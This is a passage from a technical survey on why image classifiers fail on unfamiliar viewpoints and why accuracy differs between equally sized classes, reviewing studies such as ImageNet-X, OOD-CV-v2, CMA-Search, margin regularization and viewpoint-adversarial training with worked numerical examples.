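A ratio of 1 means that a model makes errors as often on pictures with that factor as it does on average. One Vision Transformer got 16% of all pictures wrong. Its ratios for texture, blocked objects and unusual subcategories, such as a minivan among cars, were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it got 32% to 34% of those pictures wrong. Pose was among the factors it handled best, with a ratio below 1.

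A factor with a low ratio can still account for many errors. If the ratio for pose were 0.8, this model would misclassify 12.8% of the 15,031 pose pictures, or about 1,900, compared with fewer than 100 of the texture pictures. Ratios for rare factors are imprecise. With only 80 pictures of blocked objects, a measured ratio of about 2 is consistent with a true value from roughly 1.4 to 2.7.

The good results for pose don't contradict ObjectNet. ImageNet's test photographs mostly show the same usual poses as its training photographs. An unusual angle might count as a pose difference, but so would a dog facing left instead of right, or an object in a different part of the frame. ImageNet-X is therefore evidence that ordinary changes of pose cause relatively few errors, but it provides little evidence about views that ImageNet barely contains.

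Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also annotated 12,000 training pictures, but that is only about 12 per class. Annotators ticked pose when an object's pose differed from the prototypes, but they didn't record which way the object faced, so the annotations can't be used to tell whether a view that classifiers fail on was rare in training.

Across 2,200 models, the factors with high error ratios were much the same for convolutional networks and transformers, and for models trained with and without labels. Models trained on more data were more accurate on every factor but had the same relative weaknesses. Shared gaps in the data could explain this, but so could mistakes in the test labels. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked ImageNet's original labels against a later set and found the original labels least accurate for many of the factors on which the models did worst. Some answers counted as errors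 may therefore be correct.

The researchers also trained ResNet-50 repeatedly with different strengths of colour jitter, which randomly changes a picture's brightness, contrast and colours. Stronger jitter lowered the error ratios for colour and dark lighting but raised the ratio for pose. They describe this increase as harm to pose robustness, although it was small and the ratio stayed near 0.8. An error ratio can also rise while accuracy on the same pictures improves. If overall error fell from 24% to 22% and the pose ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.82, the error on pose pictures would fall from 18.7% to 18.0%.

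Colour jitter adds no views and removes none, so the change in the pose ratio must have come from something other than viewpoint coverage.

### Photographs with one unfamiliar factor

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, collected test photographs that each differ from the training photographs in one named factor, such as pose. The photographs cover ten classes, including aeroplanes, buses, chairs and sofas. For most factors, the researchers searched the web with odd word combinations such as "car+hotdog" and removed pictures that were unusual in more than one respect. For pose, they used the labels in PASCAL3D+ to keep the test poses out of the training set, then added pictures from the web. Annotators also deleted training pictures that looked too much like the test pictures. To test occlusion, the researchers pasted cut-out animals, plants and people over 40% to 60% of the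 object.

The classifiers saw only the part of each photograph inside the object's box, which largely avoids the problem that Borji found in ObjectNet. ResNet-50, first trained on ImageNet and then on the new training set, had these accuracies:

| Unfamiliar factor | That factor alone | Combined with an unfamiliar pose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 76.1% |
| Weather | 71.5% | 51.4% |
| Shape | 68.7% | not tested |
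| Texture | 67.6% | 47.1% |
| Context | 65.1% | 43.5% |
| Occlusion | 58.5% | 40.1% |

An unfamiliar pose alone lowered performance by 7.8 points, less than any other factor. Weather lowered it by 12.4 points, shape by 15.2, texture by 16.3 and context, meaning the surroundings, by 18.8. But this ranking depends on how unusual the pictures were in each respect, and there is no common unit for comparing how unusual a tilted bus is with how unusual a bus in snow is. The mix of classes also differed, with trains making up 22% of the ordinary test pictures but only 5% of the pose pictures, so some of the drop could reflect differences between classes.

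An unfamiliar pose lowered accuracy much more when something else was unfamiliar too, by about 20 points in unfamiliar weather and by 22 points in unfamiliar surroundings. In Abbas and Deny's renders, accuracy under both rotation and a change of size was close to the product of the two separate effects. Multiplying the effects in the same way here gives about 59% for an unfamiliar pose in unfamiliar surroundings, but the measured accuracy was 43.5%. An ordinary background may help a network recognise an object from a strange angle, and a test that changes only the angle would then underestimate the effect of pose.

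Zhao and colleagues also tried three kinds of augmentation that alter a picture's appearance. PixMix raised accuracy in unfamiliar weather from 71.5% to 75.6% but left accuracy on unfamiliar poses almost unchanged, at 76.0%. The other two changed accuracy on unfamiliar poses by no more than half a percentage point. The small effect on poses is consistent with a shortage of views in the training data, because these methods don't produce new views of an object, but a weakness in the architecture could also explain it.

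OOD-CV-v2 comes closest to testing missing coverage because its second round of training excluded the test poses. However, ResNet-50 had already trained on ImageNet, and PASCAL3D+ takes some of its pictures from ImageNet, so the network may have seen similar poses or even some of the same pictures. The 7.8-point loss occurred when one stage of training lacked those poses, and it could be larger for a network that had never seen them.

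### Naming an object and matching its views

An unfamiliar view can affect pose estimation more than classification. On OOD-CV-v2, a pose estimator built on ResNet-50 was within 30° of the true pose for 62.4% of ordinary pictures and 45.2% of those with unfamiliar poses. It lost more than a quarter of its accuracy, while the classifier lost less than a tenth. Training may explain some of this difference, because the pose estimator started from random weights and the classifier was pretrained on ImageNet.

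Recent tests of viewpoint change in real images often use tasks other than classification. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, described earlier, used an object-marking test in which seven pretrained models with fixed features matched small patches of a new video frame to labelled patches in the reference frames. The score was the intersection over union, which is the area the marked and correct regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or 0.67.

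With reference frames at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, DINOv3 scored 0.81 and SigLIP 2 scored 0.56. With a reference only at 0°, they scored 0.77 and 0.48. Another model, TIPS, fell further, from 0.67 to 0.46. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 had similar accuracy on ObjectNet, which suggests that features can be good for naming an object but poor for matching its parts. The comparison is rough because the video test used smaller versions of both models.

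All seven models lost accuracy fastest over the first small changes of angle. The angles are measured from the first frame of each video, which could show any side of the object, so 0° is not necessarily a common view. The results show how much a change of view affects accuracy, but not whether a low score corresponds to a view that was rare in the training photographs.

*Same Space or Not* (2026) tested whether image models could be used to identify which of four views of a scene contradicts the other three. A simple rule picked the view whose features were least similar to the rest. Nine versions of CLIP scored between 19.0% and 21.7% on 1,000 questions, where random guessing would score 25%. On questions in the "swap" category, they scored 10% or less. Scores this far below chance suggest that the rule often picks a genuine view, probably because moving the camera changes the features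 more than the contradiction does. Like the rotation tests described earlier, this test does not measure whether a model can name the objects, so a low score is not evidence that its training data lacked views of them.

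## Errors that remain when training coverage is even

Nobody has counted how many training pictures show each viewpoint for the photographic tests, but researchers who generate their own training pictures can set those counts in advance. If every class has the same number of pictures and every viewpoint is equally likely, photographers' habits cannot explain the remaining errors.

### Half a million rendered views

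In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan and colleagues took 40 computer models from each of 11 object classes and rendered each model under 1,000 random combinations of camera and lighting, producing 440,000 pictures. All the objects had the same plain material and all the pictures had the same background, so a network could not use texture or surroundings as clues.

Ten numbers describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it aims at, three for the direction that counts as up, and one for the field of view. The camera could be anywhere around the object, including underneath, at a distance of 0.5 to 8 units. The "up" direction also varied freely, so upside-down views were as common as upright ones. Each scene had one to four lights, with 11 numbers describing each light's size, position, direction and colour, so a scene had 21 to 54 parameters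 in total.

No class or viewing direction was rare in ResNet18's training set, and the test pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures. ResNet18 still classified only 75% of new pictures of the training objects correctly, and 70% of pictures of new objects from the same classes. A Vision Transformer (ViT) scored 58% and 59%, respectively. Guessing would score 9%.

When Madan and colleagues plotted the camera settings of the misclassified pictures, they saw no clear clusters by position, aim, "up" direction or field of view. They contrast this with people, who find unusual views and upside-down objects harder. However, people mostly see objects upright, while these networks trained on all orientations equally often. Moderate differences, such as an error rate of 20% on one side of an object and 30% on the other, would also be hard to see in a cloud of points.

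### How CMA-Search works

The overall error rate does not show how close errors are to correct answers. To measure this, Madan and colleagues developed CMA-Search. It uses covariance matrix adaptation, an optimisation method that works by repeated guessing and doesn't need gradients. The search over camera settings has five steps:

1. Start with a picture that the network classifies correctly. Its camera settings are the first centre, μ. A covariance matrix C controls how widely the guesses spread in each direction, and at first the spread is equal in all directions.
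2. Draw several new camera settings from a bell curve with centre μ and covariance C, staying within the range used in training.
3. Render and classify a picture for each setting. If the network gives any of them a wrong label, stop and return that picture.
4. Otherwise, rank the settings by the network's confidence in the correct class. Move μ towards those with the lowest confidence, and change C so that the next guesses spread further in the directions that reduced it.
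5. Repeat from step 2, and give up after 15 rounds.

If moving the camera left lowers confidence in "chair" from 0.9 to 0.7, while raising the camera makes no difference, the next guesses will be further left and will vary more horizontally than vertically.

The attack rate is the share of correctly classified starting pictures for which the search finds an error. Madan and colleagues ran separate searches over the camera and the lights:

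| Network | Accuracy on new pictures of training objects | Attack rate, camera | Average camera change | Attack rate, lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% |
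| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% |

The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks are convolutional and are designed to change their output less when an object shifts within the picture. DeiT is a transformer designed to need less training data than ViT.

The camera changes are percentages of the parameters' range. If position can vary by 16 units from one extreme to the other, a 1.83% change is about 0.3 units. Moving the camera sideways by that much, at the average distance from the object, changes the viewing angle by about 4°.

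Each attack rate comes from 20 starting pictures, repeated ten times, so its standard error is about 3 or 4 percentage points. Sampling noise could explain the gap between the two shift-tolerant networks, but not the larger gap between ResNet18 and the anti-aliased network.

The attack rates also fall as ordinary accuracy rises, with a correlation of about −0.95 across the seven networks. A network that misclassifies more views will usually have a misclassified view closer to any given starting point. A high attack rate may therefore add little to what accuracy already shows, although the small size of the camera changes is new information.

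Madan and colleagues tried a similar search on ImageNet photographs, using a model that generates slightly shifted views from a single picture. They found errors in ResNet18 and CLIP, but reported examples instead of error rates and left out generated views that came out blurry. They also could not confirm that the new views were typical of ImageNet.

### Even coverage that is still sparse

These training pictures covered scenes evenly but sparsely. Splitting each of the ten camera parameters into two ranges gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, so 1,000 pictures of each object average slightly less than one per cell. Combining the 40 objects in a class gives about 39 pictures per cell, but these are spread across 40 different shapes. Adding one light raises the number of cells to about two million.

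The figure of 1,024 cells somewhat overstates the problem because the ten numbers are partly redundant. The distance to the point the camera aims at doesn't affect the picture, and the three numbers for "up" only determine how far the camera rolls. That leaves seven independent quantities, which give 128 cells with about eight pictures of each object per cell. But splitting each quantity into two ranges is very coarse. Splitting each into three gives 2,187 cells, with an average of less than half a picture of each object per cell.

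The training pictures covered viewing direction densely. With 1,000 random directions around an object, a new direction is on average about 3° from the nearest one in training. If the camera's roll must also match, the average rises to roughly 14°, and the nearest training picture will usually also differ in distance, framing and lighting. The search's small camera movements could easily fit in the gaps between training pictures.

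The experiment therefore shows that a network can fail on a view even when neither the class nor the viewing direction was rare in training, but not that networks fail on pictures very similar to their training examples. Someone who found these errors without knowing how the networks were trained might have wrongly blamed missing viewpoints. The results also varied between architectures trained on the same pictures, as did the sizes of robust regions in Hamdi and Ghanem's maps.

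### Errors beside the class boundary

Madan and colleagues studied density more directly with the simple artificial classes described earlier. Every coordinate of a point is between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other, so any single coordinate distinguishes them. The networks classified over 99% of new random points correctly, but CMA-Search found an error near almost every correctly classified point until the training sets became very large.

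For example, suppose a network classifies points with 20 coordinates by adding up the coordinates and choosing the second class if the total is above 150. Totals in the first class average zero, and fewer than one in 20 million exceeds 150, so an ordinary test would almost certainly find no errors. But a point whose coordinates are all 8 belongs to the first class and has a total of 160, so the network misclassifies it.

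Madan and colleagues explain their results similarly. A network can place its boundary slightly wrong in areas where random sampling produces almost no training points. High-dimensional spaces have many such areas, and a search can reach them from ordinary points. Madan and colleagues call these errors in-distribution because the sampling procedure could produce the misclassified points, but many are out-of-distribution if the term requires an appreciable probability of being sampled.

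They also considered whether the networks had learned an erratic function with isolated spikes of error throughout the space. Their plots instead showed a single continuous region of errors next to the class boundary, which supports the explanation that the networks misplaced the boundary. This explanation is less certain for images, because they could not make such plots for the rendered objects. It is hard to define the boundary between classes such as chairs and tables.

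With more training points, the errors were further from the starting points. But in 100 dimensions, adding 20,000 misclassified points found by the search to 100,000 training points left the attack rate at 1.0. The added points came from the same range as the original training points, and Madan and colleagues liken adding them to using a slightly larger training set.

### The effect of the initial weights

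Networks trained on the same amount of data did not always behave alike. Madan and colleagues took a robust network trained on 100,000 points with 20 coordinates, then changed one source of randomness at a time:

| What changed | Average attack rate |
|---|---|
| The random choices made by CMA-Search | 0.14 |
| The random choices made during training | 0.22 |
| The training points, newly drawn from the same distribution | 0.08 |
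| The network's initial weights | 0.99 |

The network remained robust when it was trained on new points, but networks trained on the original points from new initial weights failed near almost every point. In this case, the difference in robustness came from the initial weights rather than the choice of training points.

Data still matters, because networks trained on much smaller sets were almost never robust. Madan and colleagues also began with a network they had chosen for its robustness, and the first three rows all keep its initial weights. Robust initial weights may be rare at this dataset size. Starting from a fragile network and drawing new training points would show whether different data can also make a network robust.

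The networks also had unusually narrow layers. With 20 coordinates, the hidden layers had 100, 4 and 4 units, and a layer of four units may not recover easily from poor initial weights. Madan and colleagues found that the number of units did not affect their general results on robustness, but the table may overstate how much initial weights matter in a large image classifier. Training several networks on the same images from different initial weights would measure the effect directly. A failure that appeared in only one of them would be poor evidence of a gap in the data.

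### Accuracy gaps between classes of equal size

*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* reports the 29-point gap between automobiles and cats on CIFAR-10 for models trained on 10% of the usual training set, or 500 pictures per class. The researchers used so few because models trained on the full set are close to the maximum accuracy.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet56 network on the full set. It correctly classified 83.7% of cat pictures and 92.9% of all pictures. Accuracy on cats was therefore 9 points below average, compared with 15 points below for the models trained on 10% of the data. But the error rate on cats was 2.3 times the average with the full set and only 1.7 times with the smaller one. The two studies trained their networks differently, so this comparison is rough. It suggests that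 more data improves accuracy on cats but reduces errors on other classes by a larger proportion.

The gaps are larger on ImageNet. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* reports that a ResNet-50 got every test picture right in its best class and 16% in its worst. With the 1,000 classes sorted by accuracy, another ResNet-50 averaged 88.5% on the top third and 52.6% on the bottom third. As with the ObjectNet rankings, sorting creates a gap by chance, but with 50 test pictures per class, chance alone would produce a gap of only about 14 points, and the measured gap was 36.

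Benz and colleagues tested whether particular networks caused these differences, and found that a class that is hard for one network is usually hard for the others. They measured how far each class's accuracy deviated from a network's average, then compared these deviations between architectures using cosine similarity, which in this case is the same as correlation. The similarity was above 0.93 for all pairs of architectures on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. It stayed above 0.97 when they changed the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

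In *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 11 networks pretrained on large image collections. They found that, on average, 31% of the ImageNet classes moved by more than 100 places in the accuracy ranking from one network to another. These large changes in rank are compatible with the high correlations that Benz and colleagues found, because many classes have similar accuracies. Near the middle of the ranking, a change of about 4 percentage points, or two of a class's 50 test pictures, can move the class by 100 places.

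Benz and colleagues conclude that the cause lies in the dataset. But the networks all had the same training pictures, test labels and list of competing classes, and they were all convolutional. We can't tell from their agreement which of these is responsible.

The size of the gap also depends on how a network trains. Benz and colleagues used adversarial training, which slightly alters each training picture to make it harder to classify. This increased the largest shortfall of any CIFAR-10 class from about 9 to about 30 percentage points, even on unaltered test pictures.

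### Similar classes

Benz and colleagues suggest that their CIFAR-10 network had low accuracy on cats and dogs because the two look alike. It labelled cats as dogs about as often as it labelled dogs as cats. In CIFAR-100, which sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of related classes, most errors were between classes in the same group. The network often confused one kind of person with another, but almost never labelled a person as a reptile.

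If this explanation is right, a class's accuracy depends partly on which other classes are on the list. Removing "dog" would then make cats easier to classify, even with no new cat photographs.

Similarity between classes doesn't fully explain the accuracy ranking. Automobiles and trucks look alike, but in the experiment with 10% of CIFAR-10 they were the two most accurate classes, at 91.4% and 87.1%. Birds had the second-lowest accuracy, at 70.1%, even though they don't closely resemble any other class.

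A class's accuracy also depends on how readily the network assigns its label. When Benz and colleagues added random noise to the test pictures, frogs became by far the most accurate class because the network was labeling many other things as frogs. Under frost and several other changes to the pictures, dogs replaced cats as the least accurate class.

Benz and colleagues tried to even out the accuracies by adjusting each class's weight in the loss during training. After every pass through the data, they raised the weight by 0.05 for classes below average accuracy and lowered it by the same amount for those above. The largest shortfall dropped from about 9 points to less than 3, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.1%.

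A large fixed weight on cats lowered overall accuracy much more. A weight of 100 raised accuracy on cats to 97.0%, but the average for the other nine classes fell from 94% to 57%, and overall accuracy fell to 60.9%. Changing the weights adds no information about how to tell cats from dogs, so much of the effect is to move errors from one class to another.

*Classes Are Not Equal* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main problem on balanced data is in a network's features. On long-tailed data, by contrast, the final layer tends to favour common classes. Logit adjustment can correct this, but when classes are the same size it changes every score by the same amount and has no effect. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* also found that a ResNet-50's final-layer weights had nearly the same length for every ImageNet class.

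Cui and colleagues found that models were also more likely to mistake pictures from other classes for a hard class than for an easy one. When a network labels a picture of a dog "cat", the error adds to the loss. Reducing that loss means lowering the score for "cat" on similar pictures, including some that do show cats. Cui and colleagues say these false positives dominate the learning of hard classes and lead to their low accuracy.

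### The spread of a class's features

A class can also be hard because its pictures differ greatly from one another. Kaushik and colleagues measure this with the covariance matrix of a network's features for the pictures in one class. The matrix's eigenvalues give the variance of the features along different directions. Kaushik and colleagues call the set of eigenvalues the class's spectrum, and differences between the spectra of classes spectral imbalance.

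They analyse a simple case with two classes, labelled 1 and −1, whose features follow bell curves with centres θ* and −θ*. A linear classifier with weights θ̂ chooses a class by the sign of the weighted sum of the features. Its error on class y is

error_y = Q( ⟨θ̂, θ*⟩ / √(θ̂ᵀ Σ_y θ̂) )

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds t, and Σ_y is the covariance matrix of class y. The numerator measures how far the class's centre is from the boundary. The denominator is the standard deviation of the class's features in the direction across the boundary.

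Suppose the centres of both classes are 2 units from the boundary. A class with a standard deviation of 1 has an error of Q(2), or 2.3%, while a class with a standard deviation of 2 has an error of Q(1), or 15.9%. This gap would persist even with unlimited data if the boundary stayed where it is.

However, moving the boundary to 1.33 units from the compact class and 2.67 from the spread-out one would give both classes an error of about 9.1% and barely change the average. A larger spread makes the whole task harder, but the boundary's position determines how the errors are divided between the classes.

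Kaushik and colleagues also derived the errors for a boundary learned from limited training data. With equal numbers of examples in each class, multiplying one class's eigenvalues greatly reduced accuracy on that class and slightly reduced it on the other.

In the 11 pretrained networks, ImageNet classes with larger eigenvalues had lower accuracy. The correlation averaged −0.69 when Kaushik and colleagues used the eigenvalue most strongly related to accuracy in each network. They also fitted a curve of the form λᵢ = a · i^(−b) to each class's eigenvalues, where i is an eigenvalue's rank by size. The scale a had an average correlation of −0.68 with accuracy, which accounts for a little under half of the variation in accuracy between classes. The decay rate b was not strongly related to accuracy.

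Spread depends on the network as well as the photographs. Kaushik and colleagues compared pairs of networks to test whether each network did relatively better on the classes where its spread was smaller. The difference was statistically significant in 98 of 110 comparisons, but the comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same 11 networks.

This evidence doesn't establish that spread causes errors. A network that can't tell cats from dogs may give some cats features close to those of dogs, which would increase the measured spread of cats. Kaushik and colleagues describe spectral imbalance as only one factor behind the gaps, and do not know how it arises during training. Their theory also covers only linear classifiers.

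### Changing the margins

*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* tests this explanation by changing the training method while keeping the photographs the same. It proves a bound on a classifier's error that grows with the sum

Σₖ αₖ / γₖ²

where γₖ is the margin for class k and αₖ is the average squared length of its feature vectors. If the average margin is fixed, the sum is smallest when αₖ/γₖ³ is the same for every class, so each margin should be proportional to αₖ^(1/3). A class with eight times the α of another should have twice the margin.

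The method, MR², divides all the scores for a training picture by its class's γ before applying the softmax. With γ = 2, a lead of 4 over the other classes counts as only 2, so the network needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. A second term in the loss pulls pictures of the same class closer together in the feature space if they are too far apart.

| Training data and group | Ordinary training | MR² |
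|---|---|---|
| 10% of CIFAR-10, automobiles | 91.4% | 92.1% |
| 10% of CIFAR-10, cats | 62.5% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100, easiest third of classes | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100, hardest third of classes | 56.7% | 61.9% |
| ImageNet, easiest third of classes | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet, hardest third of classes | 52.6% | 55.9% |

Hard classes improved more than easy ones without new images, so ordinary training caused part of the gap between them. On CIFAR-100, giving every class the same margin did not help, while class-specific margins alone raised accuracy on the hardest third of classes to 60.4%. But most of the gap remained, especially on ImageNet, where it fell only from 36 to 34 points.

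The margins may work for a different reason than the one given for the method. The quantity αₖ is the squared length of a class's average feature vector plus the squared spread around that average. On ImageNet, the spread was on average about a third as long as the average vector, so its square contributes only about a tenth of αₖ. Doubling the spread of such a class would raise its margin by 9%. Differences in the length of the average vector could therefore affect the margins more than differences in spread.

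### Ambiguous and wrong labels

Some errors come from the labels. Cui and colleagues show "velvet" as an example of a hard ImageNet class and point out that bags and clothes can be made of velvet. A photograph of a velvet bag could reasonably be labeled as velvet or as a bag, but the test accepts only one label. By contrast, their examples of easy classes, such as ostriches and macaws, mostly appear in simple scenes.

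If half of the test pictures for "velvet" show bags or clothes, a classifier that always names the object rather than the material would score at most 50% on velvet, even though all its answers would be reasonable. More photographs would not help if annotators chose between the two names arbitrarily. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, such errors belong to the term that remains however large the dataset becomes.

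Wrong test labels also limit the score. If 5% of a class's test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score 95%. The errors that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found in ImageNet's original labels probably account for some of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of an extreme case. For a perfect classifier to score 16%, 84% of the labels in that class would have to be wrong or ambiguous.

*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* acknowledges that its method does not address label errors or pictures that contain several classes. If several people relabeled the test pictures of the hardest classes, accepting more than one label where appropriate, the results would show how much of the performance gap between classes comes from the labels.

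### Equal counts for classes of unequal variety

The spread of a class's features can also support an explanation based on data. Cats, with their different poses, shapes and fur, may vary more than automobiles. If so, 500 pictures cover cats less densely, as with the chimes that Ma and colleagues left out of ImageNet3D.

The number of pictures needed to make up for this can grow quickly. Suppose one class varies over twice the range of another in each of five independent ways. It fills 2⁵ = 32 times the volume, so it needs 32 times as many pictures for the same density. If the more uniform class has 500 pictures, the more varied one would need 16,000. Real features are not spread this simply, so these figures are only an illustration.

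The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. The error rate on cats was 37.5% with a tenth of the training set and 16.3% with all of it, so many of the errors with the smaller set probably came from a shortage of examples. The results do not exclude the other explanations. If some cats are hard to distinguish from dogs in small pictures, errors on cats would also fall more slowly than average and eventually level off.

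Training on altered copies of the pictures has reduced the gap between easy and hard classes very little. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, a stronger set of alterations raised accuracy on the hardest third of ImageNet classes from 56.4% to 57.5%, and on the easiest third from 91.1% to 91.9%. Altered copies of a cat photograph still show the same cat, so they can't supply much of the variety that a sparsely covered class lacks.

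## Changing the data or the model to find the cause of a failure

Suppose someone says that a classifier mislabels kettles seen from behind because its training set had no such pictures. This means that the classifier would have labeled them correctly if the training set had included rear views of kettles and everything else had stayed the same. Counting the training pictures can show that those views were missing, but showing that their absence caused the error requires another training run with them included.

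Keeping everything else the same is hard. Adding 500 rear views of kettles also increases the total number of kettle images, so the classifier might improve only because it was trained on more of them. An experimenter can control for this by removing 500 front views at the same time, or by training a comparison network on 500 extra front views instead. Rendered pictures introduce another difference because they don't look quite like photographs. Changing only the initial weights can also change which inputs a network gets wrong, so each version needs several training runs.

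Even when changing the training data clearly fixes a failure, the data may not be the only cause. A different architecture trained on the original pictures might also classify the kettle correctly, in which case changing either the data or the model would have fixed the failure.

### Two datasets and two models

The smallest experiment that can measure both effects trains two models on each of two datasets and tests all four networks on the same pictures. These invented accuracies are for rear views of kettles that none of the networks trained on:

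| | Without rear views | With rear views | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Model B | 35% | 85% | 50 points |
| Gain from model | 15 points | 35 points | |

The data effect is 30 points for model A and 50 for model B. The model effect is 15 points without the rear views and 35 with them. The interaction is the difference between the two data effects, 20 points, and is positive because model B gains more from the rear views.

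With an interaction this large, there is no single way to divide the improvement from 20% to 85% between data and model. The added views account for 30 of the 65 points if they come before the model change, and 50 if they come after it.

The interaction is also harder to measure than either effect, because it combines the errors of all four cells. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each cell has five runs, the standard error of the interaction is √(4 × 3²/5), or about 2.7 points. Five runs per cell are therefore enough to detect an interaction of 20 points but not one of 4.

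### Training on the views that fail

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment close to this design in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*. They built IM3D, a set of 1,000 computer models of objects, ten from each of 100 ImageNet classes, then trained on nine objects per class and tested on the tenth. Alcorn and colleagues used only 30 objects in all when they retrained on failing poses, and their retraining helped little with new objects.

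Their method, VIAT, alternates between searching for views that fail and training on them:

min over W of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of { E[L(f_W(R(v)), yᵢ)] + λ · H(pᵢ) }

Here W is the network's weights and pᵢ is a distribution of viewpoints for object i. In *ViewFool*, Dong and colleagues maximised the part in braces, which is the average loss on views drawn from pᵢ plus a reward for spreading the views out. After the search increases this quantity, training changes the weights to reduce it.

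*ViewFool* described each viewpoint parameter with one bell curve, which can settle on only one failing region. VIAT's search, GMVFool, uses a mixture of 15 bell curves. It takes 50 search steps for every object at the start, then ten more for one object per class in each later pass through the data. Half the time, the program renders a training view of an object using the viewpoint distribution of another object in the same class. This works because the classifier tends to fail on different sofas, for example, from similar directions. Each training batch mixes renderings with ImageNet photographs at a ratio of 1 to 32.

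Ruan and colleagues compared VIAT with two simpler ways of adding renderings. The table gives accuracy on views that GMVFool found to fool each network:

| Renderings added to the photographs | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Usual views of each object | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Random views | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Views found by GMVFool | 59.6% | 83.1% |

The second row is the most useful for finding the cause. The usual views already appear often in ImageNet, so they filled few gaps in viewpoint. They still raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 10 points, probably because the network got used to renderings or saw more objects of each class. If the experiment had included only the first and last rows, readers would have credited those 10 points to the missing views. Random views then added 14 points and the searched views another 26. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs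 hardly changed, at 85.6% before VIAT and 85.7% after.

The test had only 100 objects, and views of the same object tend to succeed or fail together, so the standard error could be as high as 5 points, which is still small compared with a gain of 50 points.

VIAT therefore improved accuracy on new objects too, but much less in photographs. In videos of everyday objects, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.4% to 86.9% on cameras but only from 38.8% to 39.8% on chairs. On *ObjectNet*, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. Either training on renderings does not carry over well to photographs, or missing viewpoints cause few of the errors on *ObjectNet*, and this experiment does not show which. On other collections, the researchers tested only the classes used in VIAT's training, so the results don't show whether it helps with new classes.

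### One experiment, three interactions

*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), an extended account of VIAT, includes enough results to calculate the interaction between data and model in three ways. Each cell gives accuracy without and with VIAT:

| Test | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views found against each network | 9.0% → 59.6% | 29.1% → 83.1% | +3 points |
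| ImageNet-V+ | 15.7% → 31.3% | 11.8% → 75.5% | +48 points |
| Small camera movements around the usual view | 41% → 77% | 78% → 94% | −20 points |

In the first test, the two networks appear to benefit about equally from the new views. But the search ran separately against each network, so the test pictures differ from cell to cell.

ImageNet-V+ tests every network on the same 100,000 pictures. ResNet-50 scored 4 points higher than ViT-B/16 before VIAT and 44 points lower after it. Comparing the architectures only on the original data would have made the choice between them seem almost irrelevant. However, the pictures come from a search against a ViT-B/16, which probably lowered that network's starting score. They also show the 1,000 IM3D objects, most of which VIAT trains on, so part of the 48-point change in the gap could reflect how well each network memorized particular objects.

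In the third test, the program averages a network's outputs over many small random camera movements, which makes it possible to prove that the averaged answer will not change if the camera moves less than some distance. ViT-B/16 gained less than ResNet-50, but it had only 22 points left to gain. The odds of a correct answer rose by similar factors, 4.8 for ResNet-50 and 4.4 for ViT-B/16, and the interaction almost disappears on this measure.

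VIAT raised accuracy on ImageNet-V+ by 14 to 24 points for the five convolutional networks tested and by 44 to 64 points for the three transformers. The transformers were also larger, so their greater gains could be due to architecture, size or both.

VIAT also makes it hard to separate the effects of data and model. Its search looks for views that fool the network being trained, so ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 trained on different renderings. The results for training on usual and random views give a cleaner comparison. Training on random views instead of usual ones raised accuracy by 14 points for ResNet-50 and 21 for ViT-B/16, although the test pictures still differed between the networks.

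### Nearly a hundred thousand objects

VIAT's 900 training objects are few compared with what CLIP learns from. For *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) assembled 4.6 million captioned pictures of about 95,000 objects in 1,600 categories. They rendered each of 24,495 computer models from 100 random viewpoints in the upper hemisphere and took the rest of the pictures from videos of real objects. A language model wrote the captions. Like other models, it had trouble with odd angles and might call a couch a bed, so the researchers included the correct category in each request.

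They then fine-tuned CLIP-style models on these pictures and on ImageNet's training photographs. They added a second loss to the usual one for matching pictures to captions. For each object, this loss selects the five views whose features lie farthest from the object's weighted average and pulls those features towards the average. They left the other views alone because pulling everything together could erase useful distinctions. In the smallest model, training changed 6.6 million of the 151 million parameters.

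Average accuracy on four viewpoint tests rose by about 9 to 10 points for three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. For the smallest, ViT-B/32, the results varied widely between tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ (renderings) | 37.1% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet-V (renderings) | 54.4% | 61.9% |
| Unfamiliar poses in OOD-CV (photographs) | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| MIRO (120 objects from many angles) | 33.0% | 35.4% |
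| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 65.0% |
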